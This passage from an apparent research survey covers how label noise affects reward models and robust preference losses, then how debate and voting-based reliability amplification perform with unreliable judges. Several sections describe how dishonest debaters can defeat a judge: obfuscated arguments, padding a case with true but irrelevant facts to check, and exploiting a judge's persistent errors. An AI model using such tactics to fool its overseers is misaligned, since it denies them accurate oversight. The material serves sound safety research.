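Wu swapped labels in HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers, and trained reward models on the results. These are the figures for the smaller of two models, which has 86 million parameters:

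| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Verdicts that differ from the clean model's | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 0.15 |

Swapping about 16% of labels halved the average score gap, though it took 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters. The Bradley–Terry calculation predicts that halving a small gap takes 25%, and a large gap less, so the 2-billion-parameter model was more robust than expected. Wu warns that a developer who monitors accuracy would miss the weakened signal. But random flips should leave accuracy mostly intact because they preserve the direction of preferences, and the smaller gaps are harmless if the training method rescales rewards, as GRPO does.

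The changed verdicts are more worrying. With 30% of labels swapped, roughly 12% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points even though about 20% of verdicts changed. Some of these differences would appear between any two training runs. The correlation with length grew as the share of swapped labels rose to 30%, which suggests that a reward model relies more on superficial features as the real signal weakens.

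*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones instead of reversing them. The reward model's score on RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random labels and to 0.757 with 50%. Because a random label is correct about half the time, this is equivalent to reversing roughly 12.5% and 25% of the labels.

Wrong labels can average out even when they stay fixed throughout training, as they did in Rolnick and colleagues' image experiments. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels were wrong throughout training, yet the results followed the same scaling trend as with correct labels, though less closely. The paper's theory predicts that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend appears.

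### Errors concentrated on certain pairs

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tied errors to features in simulated robot control. They used RIME, a training method that filters out labels its reward model finds implausible. These are the average returns over five runs with 30% of labels wrong, where higher is better:

| Which labels are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
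|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the reward model is least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mixture of the last two kinds | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Errors tied to features did more harm than random ones on two of the three robots, but not on the walker. The standard deviations between runs were mostly above 80 points, so only the larger differences are reliable. Filtering also lost much of its advantage. On HalfCheetah, RIME was the best of four methods in only 6% of cases, although it was the only one that removes wrong labels.

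Wu likewise found that swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Yet real labellers can get many close pairs wrong without doing much damage. Li, Kethireddy and Das had a small vision-language model compare images of a pole balancing on a cart. The model was wrong on 46% of pairs, mostly those with similar images, but the policy trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random.

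These results are compatible because errors on close pairs are mild if the labeller is guessing, but not if the labeller consistently prefers the worse answer. A labeller who guesses on close pairs has a flip rate of one half there, so the reward model learns nothing about them. Swapping every close pair raises the flip rate to 1, and the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer in those pairs.

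### Robust preference optimisation

DPO uses β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the score of an answer y, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give it, and β is a constant. The loss L on a comparison is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of its label. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) replace L with

[(1 − h) × L(label as given) − h × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2h)

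This is Natarajan and colleagues' correction with a single flip rate, h. If 65% of labels favor A and h is 0.25, the corrected weight on A winning is (0.75 × 0.65 − 0.25 × 0.35)/0.5 = 0.8, which is the value before any labels were flipped. Conservative DPO, an earlier remedy, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other. It gives a weight of 0.575, so the gap between A and B, already narrowed by the flipped labels, narrows further.

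Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 preference labels, 40% of which were flipped. The average reward was 0.99 with the robust loss, the same as with clean labels, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. When they trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the average reward was 0.94 with the robust loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.78 with the ordinary loss. The task was fairly easy because they had removed pairs whose rewards differed by less than 0.1.

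The robust loss assumes that h is known, below one half and the same for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues knew h in the experiment because they had set it themselves. They suggest that developers tune it by cross-validation. Overestimating h is worse than underestimating it. If the true rate is 25% but the developer assumes 10%, the corrected weight in the example is 0.69, and some shrinkage remains. If the developer assumes 40%, the weight is 1.25, which no probability can reach, so training can keep widening the gap without limit.

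The correction also increases errors that depend on a feature of the answer, such as its length. The labeller who sometimes picks the longer answer changes 10% of labels. If the developer sets h to 0.1, the longer of two equally good answers gets a corrected weight of 0.625 instead of 0.6, and its bonus grows from 0.41 to 0.51 points.

Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need to know h by choosing a loss ℓ for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals a constant K, where z is the score gap in favor of the correct answer. Flips turn the average loss into

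(1 − h)ℓ(z) + hℓ(−z) = (1 − 2h)ℓ(z) + hK

The scores that minimise this loss also minimise the loss on clean labels. Nishimori and colleagues argue that the method even handles one-sided errors, because swapping the two answers in a pair also swaps the label. The argument holds for a labeller who favours whichever answer comes first, if the order is random. It fails for their own example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, because that annotator picks GPT-4's answer in either position.

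Pan and colleagues allow the error rate to differ between items. Their method compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the labels that fit worst. This can remove isolated mistakes, but if the labeller makes the same mistake on every similar answer, the wrong labels agree with one another and the method won't drop them.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

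A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens when the answers the policy is likely to give all receive nearly the same reward. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of these rewards to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound.

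They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using a stronger reward model as the gold standard. All rewards were on the same overall scale:

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
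| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold standard | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold order with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model improved the policy more than the gold standard did. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation partly reflects the experiment's design, because the two perfectly accurate models also had the lowest variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

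Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the imperfect reward models, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall, which is the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. A public reward model with low accuracy had the highest variance for every policy that Razin and colleagues tried. Training with it raised its scores the most but did not produce the best policies. In best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the answers matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

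*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 models to answer questions and scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The evidence is weak, because the reward models that scored the final policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best ones used in training. Variation in the rewards doesn't fully explain the results, because the most successful reward models gave more varied rewards for relevance and completeness but less varied ones for factuality.

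### More items or more labels per item

A developer with a budget of 30,000 labels could label 30,000 pairs once, or label 10,000 pairs three times and take the majority. With independent flips at rate h, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3h² − 2h³. Multiplying the number of pairs by (1 − 2 × error rate)² gives the number of clean labels that would be about as useful:

| Flip rate | One label on 30,000 pairs | Majority of three on 10,000 pairs |
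|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19,200 | 8,900 |
| 25% | 7,500 | 4,700 |
| 40% | 1,200 | 880 |

Collecting one label per comparison is better at every flip rate, though the advantage shrinks as labels get noisier. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that supports the same conclusion for some binary comparisons when the budget is large enough.

The calculation assumes that new pairs are free. At a flip rate of 25%, three labels per pair are better once producing a pair costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a label. That could easily happen if each answer is a long piece of work by an agent and the labeller is a cheap model. Repeated labels also help estimate h, since two independent labels on the same pair disagree with probability 2h(1 − h).

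Neither option removes persistent errors, so a developer who suspects them would do better to spend part of the budget on a labeller that makes different mistakes.

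## Whether debate works with an unreliable judge

In a debate, the judge checks only the step on which the two debaters disagree, but it can still get that step wrong. If the judge errs at random with probability h, an honest debater who would otherwise always win wins with probability 1 − h, so honesty remains the better strategy as long as h is below one half. Persistent mistakes are more dangerous because debaters can learn to exploit them during training.

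### A judge whose answers vary

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) works out what debate can do when the judge's answers are random. The judge answers any question yes or no, with a fixed probability of yes for each question, and draws a fresh answer each time the question is asked.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Someone has to decide whether each study has a clear flaw, and asking people about every study would cost too much. Instead, Alice carries out the whole review and states how likely the judge is to say yes at each step that calls for a judgment. A random draw with that probability decides the answer. Bob can stop the debate at any step where the stated probability looks wrong. The judge then answers that one question many times, and Alice wins if the share of yes answers is close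 to the stated probability. If Bob never stops the debate, the review's conclusion stands.

Small errors in the stated probabilities could add up over a long task, so the proof limits how sensitive the task can be to them. A task is K-Lipschitz if changing the judge's probabilities by at most δ, on any number of questions, changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ. For example, if a task's final answer is the majority answer to many yes-or-no questions, each with a 70% chance of a yes, the probabilities have to fall by 20 percentage points before the majority flips, so K is about 5. If the final answer is yes only when all of 1,000 questions get a yes, and each yes is almost certain, lowering every probability by 0.01 points lowers the chance of a final yes by almost 10 points, so K is about 1,000.

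To settle one dispute, the judge answers the disputed question r times, where

r = 192 d² ln(100), with d = 150K rounded up

When K is 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. When K is 5, r is nearly 500 million. The paper's main achievement is that r doesn't depend on the length of the task unless K does, but r is still enormous, mostly because the proof requires so much precision. When K is 1, Alice loses if the share of yes answers is off by 1/600 or more.

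These constants can be improved. A standard tighter inequality would cut the 19.9 million to about 3.3 million, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend trusting over the ones above. But no adjustment of this kind would make the number small enough for human judges. A model judge could answer a question millions of times, though doing so for one dispute would be very expensive.

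In return, the protocol tolerates any amount of random variation in single answers, as long as the whole task reaches the right conclusion with a probability of at least two thirds. It doesn't tolerate persistent error, because it compares Alice's claims with the judge's usual answer. If the judge has a 95% chance of accepting a program that crashes on an empty list, the debater who states a probability of 95% wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with a judge who gives wrong answers to a subset of questions.

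### Twenty-three readings

The judge needs far fewer answers if they are always right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that an error-free judge has to read. They represent the task as a circuit of s logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming a gate takes log₂(s) bits. The judge reads those, then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of

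log₂(s) + 3

For a circuit of about a million gates (2^20), that is 23 bits. This number can't be reduced much further. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits, or at least log₂(n) − 3 if it chooses what to read at random.

Now suppose the judge misreads each bit 5% of the time. The chance that all 23 readings are right is 0.95^23, or 31%. If the errors are random, the judge can read each bit nine times and take the majority, which requires 207 readings instead of 23. The majority is wrong about once in 30,000 times, so the chance of any mistake among the 23 bits falls from 69% to about 0.08%. If the errors are persistent, rereading doesn't correct them, and the chance of a mistake stays at 69%.

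These mistakes help a dishonest Alice more than an honest one. If Alice is honest, every gate is correct, so a judge that misreads the name of the gate checks another correct one. Only the last three readings can make her lose the debate, and the judge gets all three right 86% of the time. If Alice has lied about one gate, the judge needs 20 correct readings to find that gate before it can start the check.

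The illustration is pessimistic, because reading the name of a gate is much easier than deciding whether a step in an argument follows. A judge that errs only on the final check, and does so 5% of the time, fails in 5% of debates. A real judge's failure rate depends on how much work it takes to find and understand the disputed step.

### Arguments that survive small errors

Alice can also win by making the error in her argument too hard for Bob to find. Suppose she claims that a large number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. She splits the smaller numbers into ranges and states that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so they know at least one of these statements is false. But finding out which would require factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Even a perfect judge can't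 help if Bob can't identify a false statement. Researchers call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice still splits a claim into subclaims, but Bob now only has to estimate the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't reliably find one where Bob is off by more than a percentage point, so an obfuscated argument gains her almost nothing. At the last level, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimate.

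An honest Alice can win this game only if the argument is stable. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold even if the errors occur in the most harmful combination. The first version of the protocol, from 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities, which broke the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

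Suppose a claim depends on whether most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. The judge must get at least 17 of those 66 wrong to flip the majority, so ρ is about 4. If each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong up to about 20% of the time, but only if the errors come in batches of 17. If the errors are independent, a 5% error rate almost never flips the majority, and even a 20% rate flips it less than 1% of the time. A claim that needs all of its q subclaims to be true has a ρ of q, because one error is enough to change the conclusion.

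Stability also limits how much the judge's errors can grow over several levels. If the judge is wrong on each bottom-level question with probability at most ε, applying the definition at each of d levels shows that the final answer is wrong with probability at most ρ^d × ε. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, this bound is 1,024 × ε, so guaranteeing a 90% chance of a correct answer requires an error rate of about 0.01%. If the judge always gets a question wrong, ε is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The argument may still reach the right answer, since a majority of 66 out of 99 remains a majority after 16 wrong verdicts, whether or not the judge would repeat those errors.

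Without stability, false claims still lose on average, but so do some true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, because the protocol can't distinguish unstable true arguments from unstable false ones. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense, and the researchers suggest checking them by computer. The method is also limited to a few subclaims per level, because the size of the program that Bob needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion when q is 10.

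### Objecting to sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of arguments with a simpler protocol. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and Alice loses at once if the sensitivity is above ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

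Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim when in fact most don't. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a paper picked at random from them has at least a one-in-four chance of being one she is wrong about. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about a single one would change the conclusion. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive and win without checking any paper.

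In general, if Alice's answer is wrong, each level gives at least a 1/ρ chance of moving to another wrong answer, so over d levels the judge catches Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is only 1 in 1,024. An honest Alice never loses, so the developer can repeat the debate and treat a single loss as proof of a false claim. About 4,700 repetitions give a 99% chance of catching a false claim. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can only put questions to the judge, because it would still need on the order of ρ^d judgments.

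All of this assumes that the final judgment is correct. If the judge errs at random 5% of the time, an honest Alice loses 5% of debates and a dishonest one may lose only 5.09%. Telling them apart with 99% reliability would take about 1.3 million debates, and the developer would have to know the judge's error rate very precisely. Repeating each final judgment and taking the majority verdict requires far fewer judgments. With 15 judgments per debate, the chance that an honest Alice loses even one of 4,700 debates is below 0.1%, and the total is about 70,000 judgments.

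If the judge's errors are persistent, an honest Alice loses whenever Bob's pick leads to a true statement that the judge always rejects, and a dishonest Alice can build her argument from false statements that the judge always accepts.

### A judge who is wrong on an unknown share of questions

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, has suggested rules that would tolerate some persistent errors. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a fraction e of questions, and nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction e of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.

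Bob can therefore imitate any pattern of errors the judge might have. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives every such pattern. A rule covering every possible question would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob to determine whether a given question is marked. The developer can check that the copy doesn't mark too many questions by testing it on a random sample.

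Irving also points out the main weakness of this idea, which is that the share of questions a judge gets wrong depends on which questions are counted. A judge might be wrong on 1% of the questions that people ordinarily ask. But debaters choose which questions reach the judge, and trained debaters could end up asking only questions from that 1%. The judge would then be wrong every time without exceeding the limit. The developer could instead measure the share over the questions that trained debaters ask. The developer can observe those, but has no guarantee that the judge is right on most of them. These questions also change as the debaters learn, just as J changed with the policy's answers in reinforcement learning.

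The rule can also be too strict. One reader of the proposal imagined a debate about whether a particular program ever stops running. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could mark every one of them, and Alice could never prove anything she couldn't already prove without the judge. This is harder if Bob has to choose the rule before seeing the claim, but then Alice's argument has to survive only the errors Bob could anticipate.

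The same reader asked how anyone could measure e when the correct answers are unknown. Irving replied that, for some questions, a larger and more expert team could provide better answers for comparison. Failing that, a developer could raise e until debate stops making progress on the task and then lower it a little. The second method finds the largest error rate the developer can allow for while debate still makes progress, and that rate may be lower than the judge's real error rate.

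According to Li and colleagues, a 2026 protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi gives similar guarantees with one prover instead of two debaters. It works for computations that would still be correct if a small fraction of the judge's answers were corrupted. The guarantees still depend on knowing that this fraction is small for the questions that come up.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Early experiments with debate often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped, partly because the debaters could quote the relevant passages. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak model judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

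Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps on such tasks. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check. One copy of a strong model proposed and defended an answer, and another, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the answer correct or incorrect. In the consultancy version, there was no critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for recognising correct answers with the F1 score for recognising wrong ones. They also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the answer for itself:

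| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

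The gains in the last two rows are indistinguishable from zero. In both pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had nothing useful to add. The judges also checked less once a critic was present and tended to summarise its opinion instead. Because the two problems always occurred together, the experiment can't show whether either one alone would make debate useless. With only five pairings, general ability could also explain part of the difference.

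Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. The FPR fell by 7 to 10 points and the rate of wrongful rejections barely changed, so J rose by about 0.07 to 0.10. The size of the gain depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved consultancy and cut the first gain in the table from 14.0 points to 7.3.

The judges that benefited scored within 3 points of their critics. They seem to have gained most of the critic's accuracy, so they probably adopted many of its mistakes too. These critics were free to agree with the proposed answer, and nobody had trained them to win. A critic trained to persuade the judge might be less reliable.

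Later rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For labelling answers, Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest asking for only one independent critique. They did not train a policy on the labels, so later rounds could still be useful in training.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

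In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate corrects a judge's existing mistakes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after each debate.

About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, percentages that match 38 and 53 right answers from 92 people. Consultancy left accuracy at about 50%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but with so few people, the final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing.

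Model judges had mixed results. These are the figures for judges without any planted beliefs:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, the change is about a dozen verdicts out of nearly 200. Each debate also appears twice, with the arguments in a different order, so the verdicts provide less evidence than the same number from separate debates would.

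The title overstates the contrast between people and models. Most of the model judges were right at least 85% of the time before the debate, so they had little to correct, and all but Gemma were still far more accurate than people afterwards. A fairer comparison comes from another part of the experiment, in which Carro and colleagues wrote a false belief into the models' instructions, which works much like a persistent error. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%.

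The models may have been following their instructions when they kept the false belief, so this isn't a perfect test of a sincerely mistaken judge. It still shows that a good argument for the truth often fails to correct an error built into the judge. A panel of judges may not solve this either, because its members may share the error. Voting after the debate raised the accuracy of groups of people from 43.1% to 62.5%, but it did not significantly help groups of models.

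### When limited checking hurts

A judge who can check a few facts should do better than one who can't check any. In a small experiment with invented countries, the opposite happened. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about the countries' history and politics, with one copy defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both had a full description of the country. The judge did not, but could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported particular statements. The dishonest debater won this often:

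| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the last, which comes from 39. The increase for the larger judge is too big to be chance. For the smaller judge, only the result with two checks stands out much from chance.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. Sometimes the honest debater made a claim that was right in essence, but the fact-checking model answered no when the judge asked about it. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the party had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the model should have replied that the text didn't address the question. This kind of error accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.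 Other times, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then accepted the rest of the argument, which accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

A better fact-checker would fix the first problem. The second is harder to fix, because the judge drew the wrong conclusion even though every check gave a correct answer. A dishonest debater could also exploit it by including many true statements that the judge is likely to check.

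### Judge noise in debate experiments

None of these experiments varied the judge's noise directly. They changed the judge model, its beliefs, the number of judges or the facts it could check, and each change affects the kind of errors as well as their rate. *Rate or Fate?* reversed test results at chosen rates to see how much noise GRPO could tolerate. A similar experiment for debate would reverse a random 10%, 20% or 30% of an accurate judge's verdicts, then compare debaters trained on those verdicts with debaters trained by a judge that makes as many mistakes, but all on one kind of question.

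Some researchers have trained models through debate, but they did not control the judge's errors. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less exploitation than ordinary AI feedback did. Debate can therefore reduce how much a policy learns to exploit its judge's persistent errors, but the debaters still have a reason to look for them.

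## Whether repetition and voting can keep amplification reliable

If each decision takes ten calls to the model, even a failure rate of one in a million grows to near certainty within seven rounds of amplification. In 2016 Christiano proposed making the model more reliable between rounds, which he called reliability amplification. The developer gives each question to three copies of the model. The copies discuss it, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random.

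### Three copies and a vote

If each of the three copies goes wrong independently with probability e, the chance that at least two go wrong and the vote fails is about 3e², or 0.03% when e is 1%. At that error rate, exactly one copy goes wrong in about 2.9% of cases. If the winner were picked at random in those cases, the bad proposal would win a third of them, and the overall failure rate would stay at about 1%. Voting helps only if the two good copies pick a good proposal more often than chance. If they always pick a good one, the failure rate falls from e to about 3e². If the bad proposal still wins in a tenth of those cases, the failure rate falls only to about 0.3%.

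The repair has to cut the failure rate by a larger factor than the next round of amplification raises it. Ten calls per decision multiply a small failure rate by ten, so one perfect repair followed by one round of amplification turns a failure rate of e into about 30e². That is smaller than e only if e is below about 3%. A starting rate of 1% falls to 0.3%, then 0.03%, then 0.0002%, while a starting rate of 5% rises to 7% and then 13%. If the lone bad proposal wins one vote in ten, the repair cuts a small failure rate only to about a third, and the rate roughly triples every round no matter how low it starts.

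Repair also makes the model less capable, because the copies spend time arguing. Let each repair divide the failure rate by R and cost Δ in capability, and let each round of amplification multiply the failure rate by R′ and add Δ′ in capability. The model can improve in both respects if

Δ′ / ln R′ > Δ / ln R

Suppose one round of amplification adds five points of capability and multiplies failures by ten, while each repair lowers capability by one point and cuts failures to a third. Offsetting the round's increase in failures takes about 2.1 repairs, which leaves a net gain of 2.9 points. If each repair removed three points, there would be no gain. Christiano considered it plausible but far from certain that amplification would add more capability than the repairs remove.

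Engineers have long made computers reliable by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. Christiano gave three reasons why this is harder with models:

- A calculation has one right result, but a question can have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random, the good copies will rarely agree with each other. Unless they can settle on one answer, the failure rate stays at 1%. In a long task, each copy may also be following its own plan, and choosing one copy's action commits the others to a plan they can't continue.
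- The copies need roughly equal abilities. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the other two might always win them over. The failure rate would then be the chance that any of the three is bad, which is about 3%, so the vote would triple it.
- The copies have less time to think about the question itself, since they also have to criticise each other's proposals.

### Questions on which the model usually fails

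One reader of the proposal objected that voting makes things worse on questions where the model is likely to fail. If each copy is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three copies is right 35% of the time, and a vote of eleven only 25%. Christiano's proposal excludes such questions by assumption. It assumes that a copy behaves well on every question with probability 1 − e, so failure depends on which copy the developer draws. Questions that reliably cause failure belong to a separate problem, which Christiano called security amplification. The reader doubted that the two problems can be separated, and expected particular inputs to cause failures.

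Evidence from language models suggests that voting helps only where the judge is usually right. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B judge criteria for coding work nine times each. On 19.8% of the criteria, most of the nine calls were wrong. For these criteria, a single call was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of five only 4.4%. On the other 80.2%, a majority of seven was right 99.6% of the time. Adding votes therefore raises this judge's accuracy to at most about 80%.

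A rise in average accuracy can hide the problems on which voting makes a model less accurate. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), two small models answered 198 hard science problems. Voting raised their average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other. Gains of as much as 70 points on a few problems outweighed the losses on many others. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 nano, where voting lowered accuracy by nine points on a group of questions that the model answered correctly only 13% of the time.

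Overall accuracy can also rise and then fall as the developer adds votes, as *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) showed. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time on half the items and 45% of the time on the other half. A single vote is right 65% of the time on average, and a majority of nine is right 69% of the time. With 25 votes, accuracy falls back to 65%, and it approaches 50% as more are added. This happens because extra votes soon add little accuracy on the easier items but keep lowering it on the harder ones.

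### A million steps without an error

Voting can be extremely effective if the model usually answers each question correctly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a model-based system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly.

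Each call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, handled a single move. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next step.

The chance of a wrong step follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and swap the right votes with the wrong ones. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. Since every winning sequence has such a partner, the chance that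 a step goes wrong is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

For a model that is right 99% of the time:

| Lead required (k) | Average calls per step | Expected errors in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 102 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more calls and cuts errors by a factor of about 100. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini erred on roughly one call in 1,000, so if errors are independent, a lead of three should leave about 0.001 expected errors over the whole puzzle.

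The cost is low only because the task is split into single steps. If one call handles m steps, all of them have to be right for the vote to count, and the expected cost grows as 1/p^(m − 1). At 99% per-step accuracy, the task costs about 2.7 times as much with 100 steps per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

The formula also holds only if errors are independent between calls on the same step. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on each of 10,000 steps, and it got none wrong both times. But in the full run, when they counted long or badly formatted responses, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict. Discarding such responses removed many of these cases, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that in a long task, one step with an unusually high error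 rate can be enough to cause failure.

### When a few steps are hard

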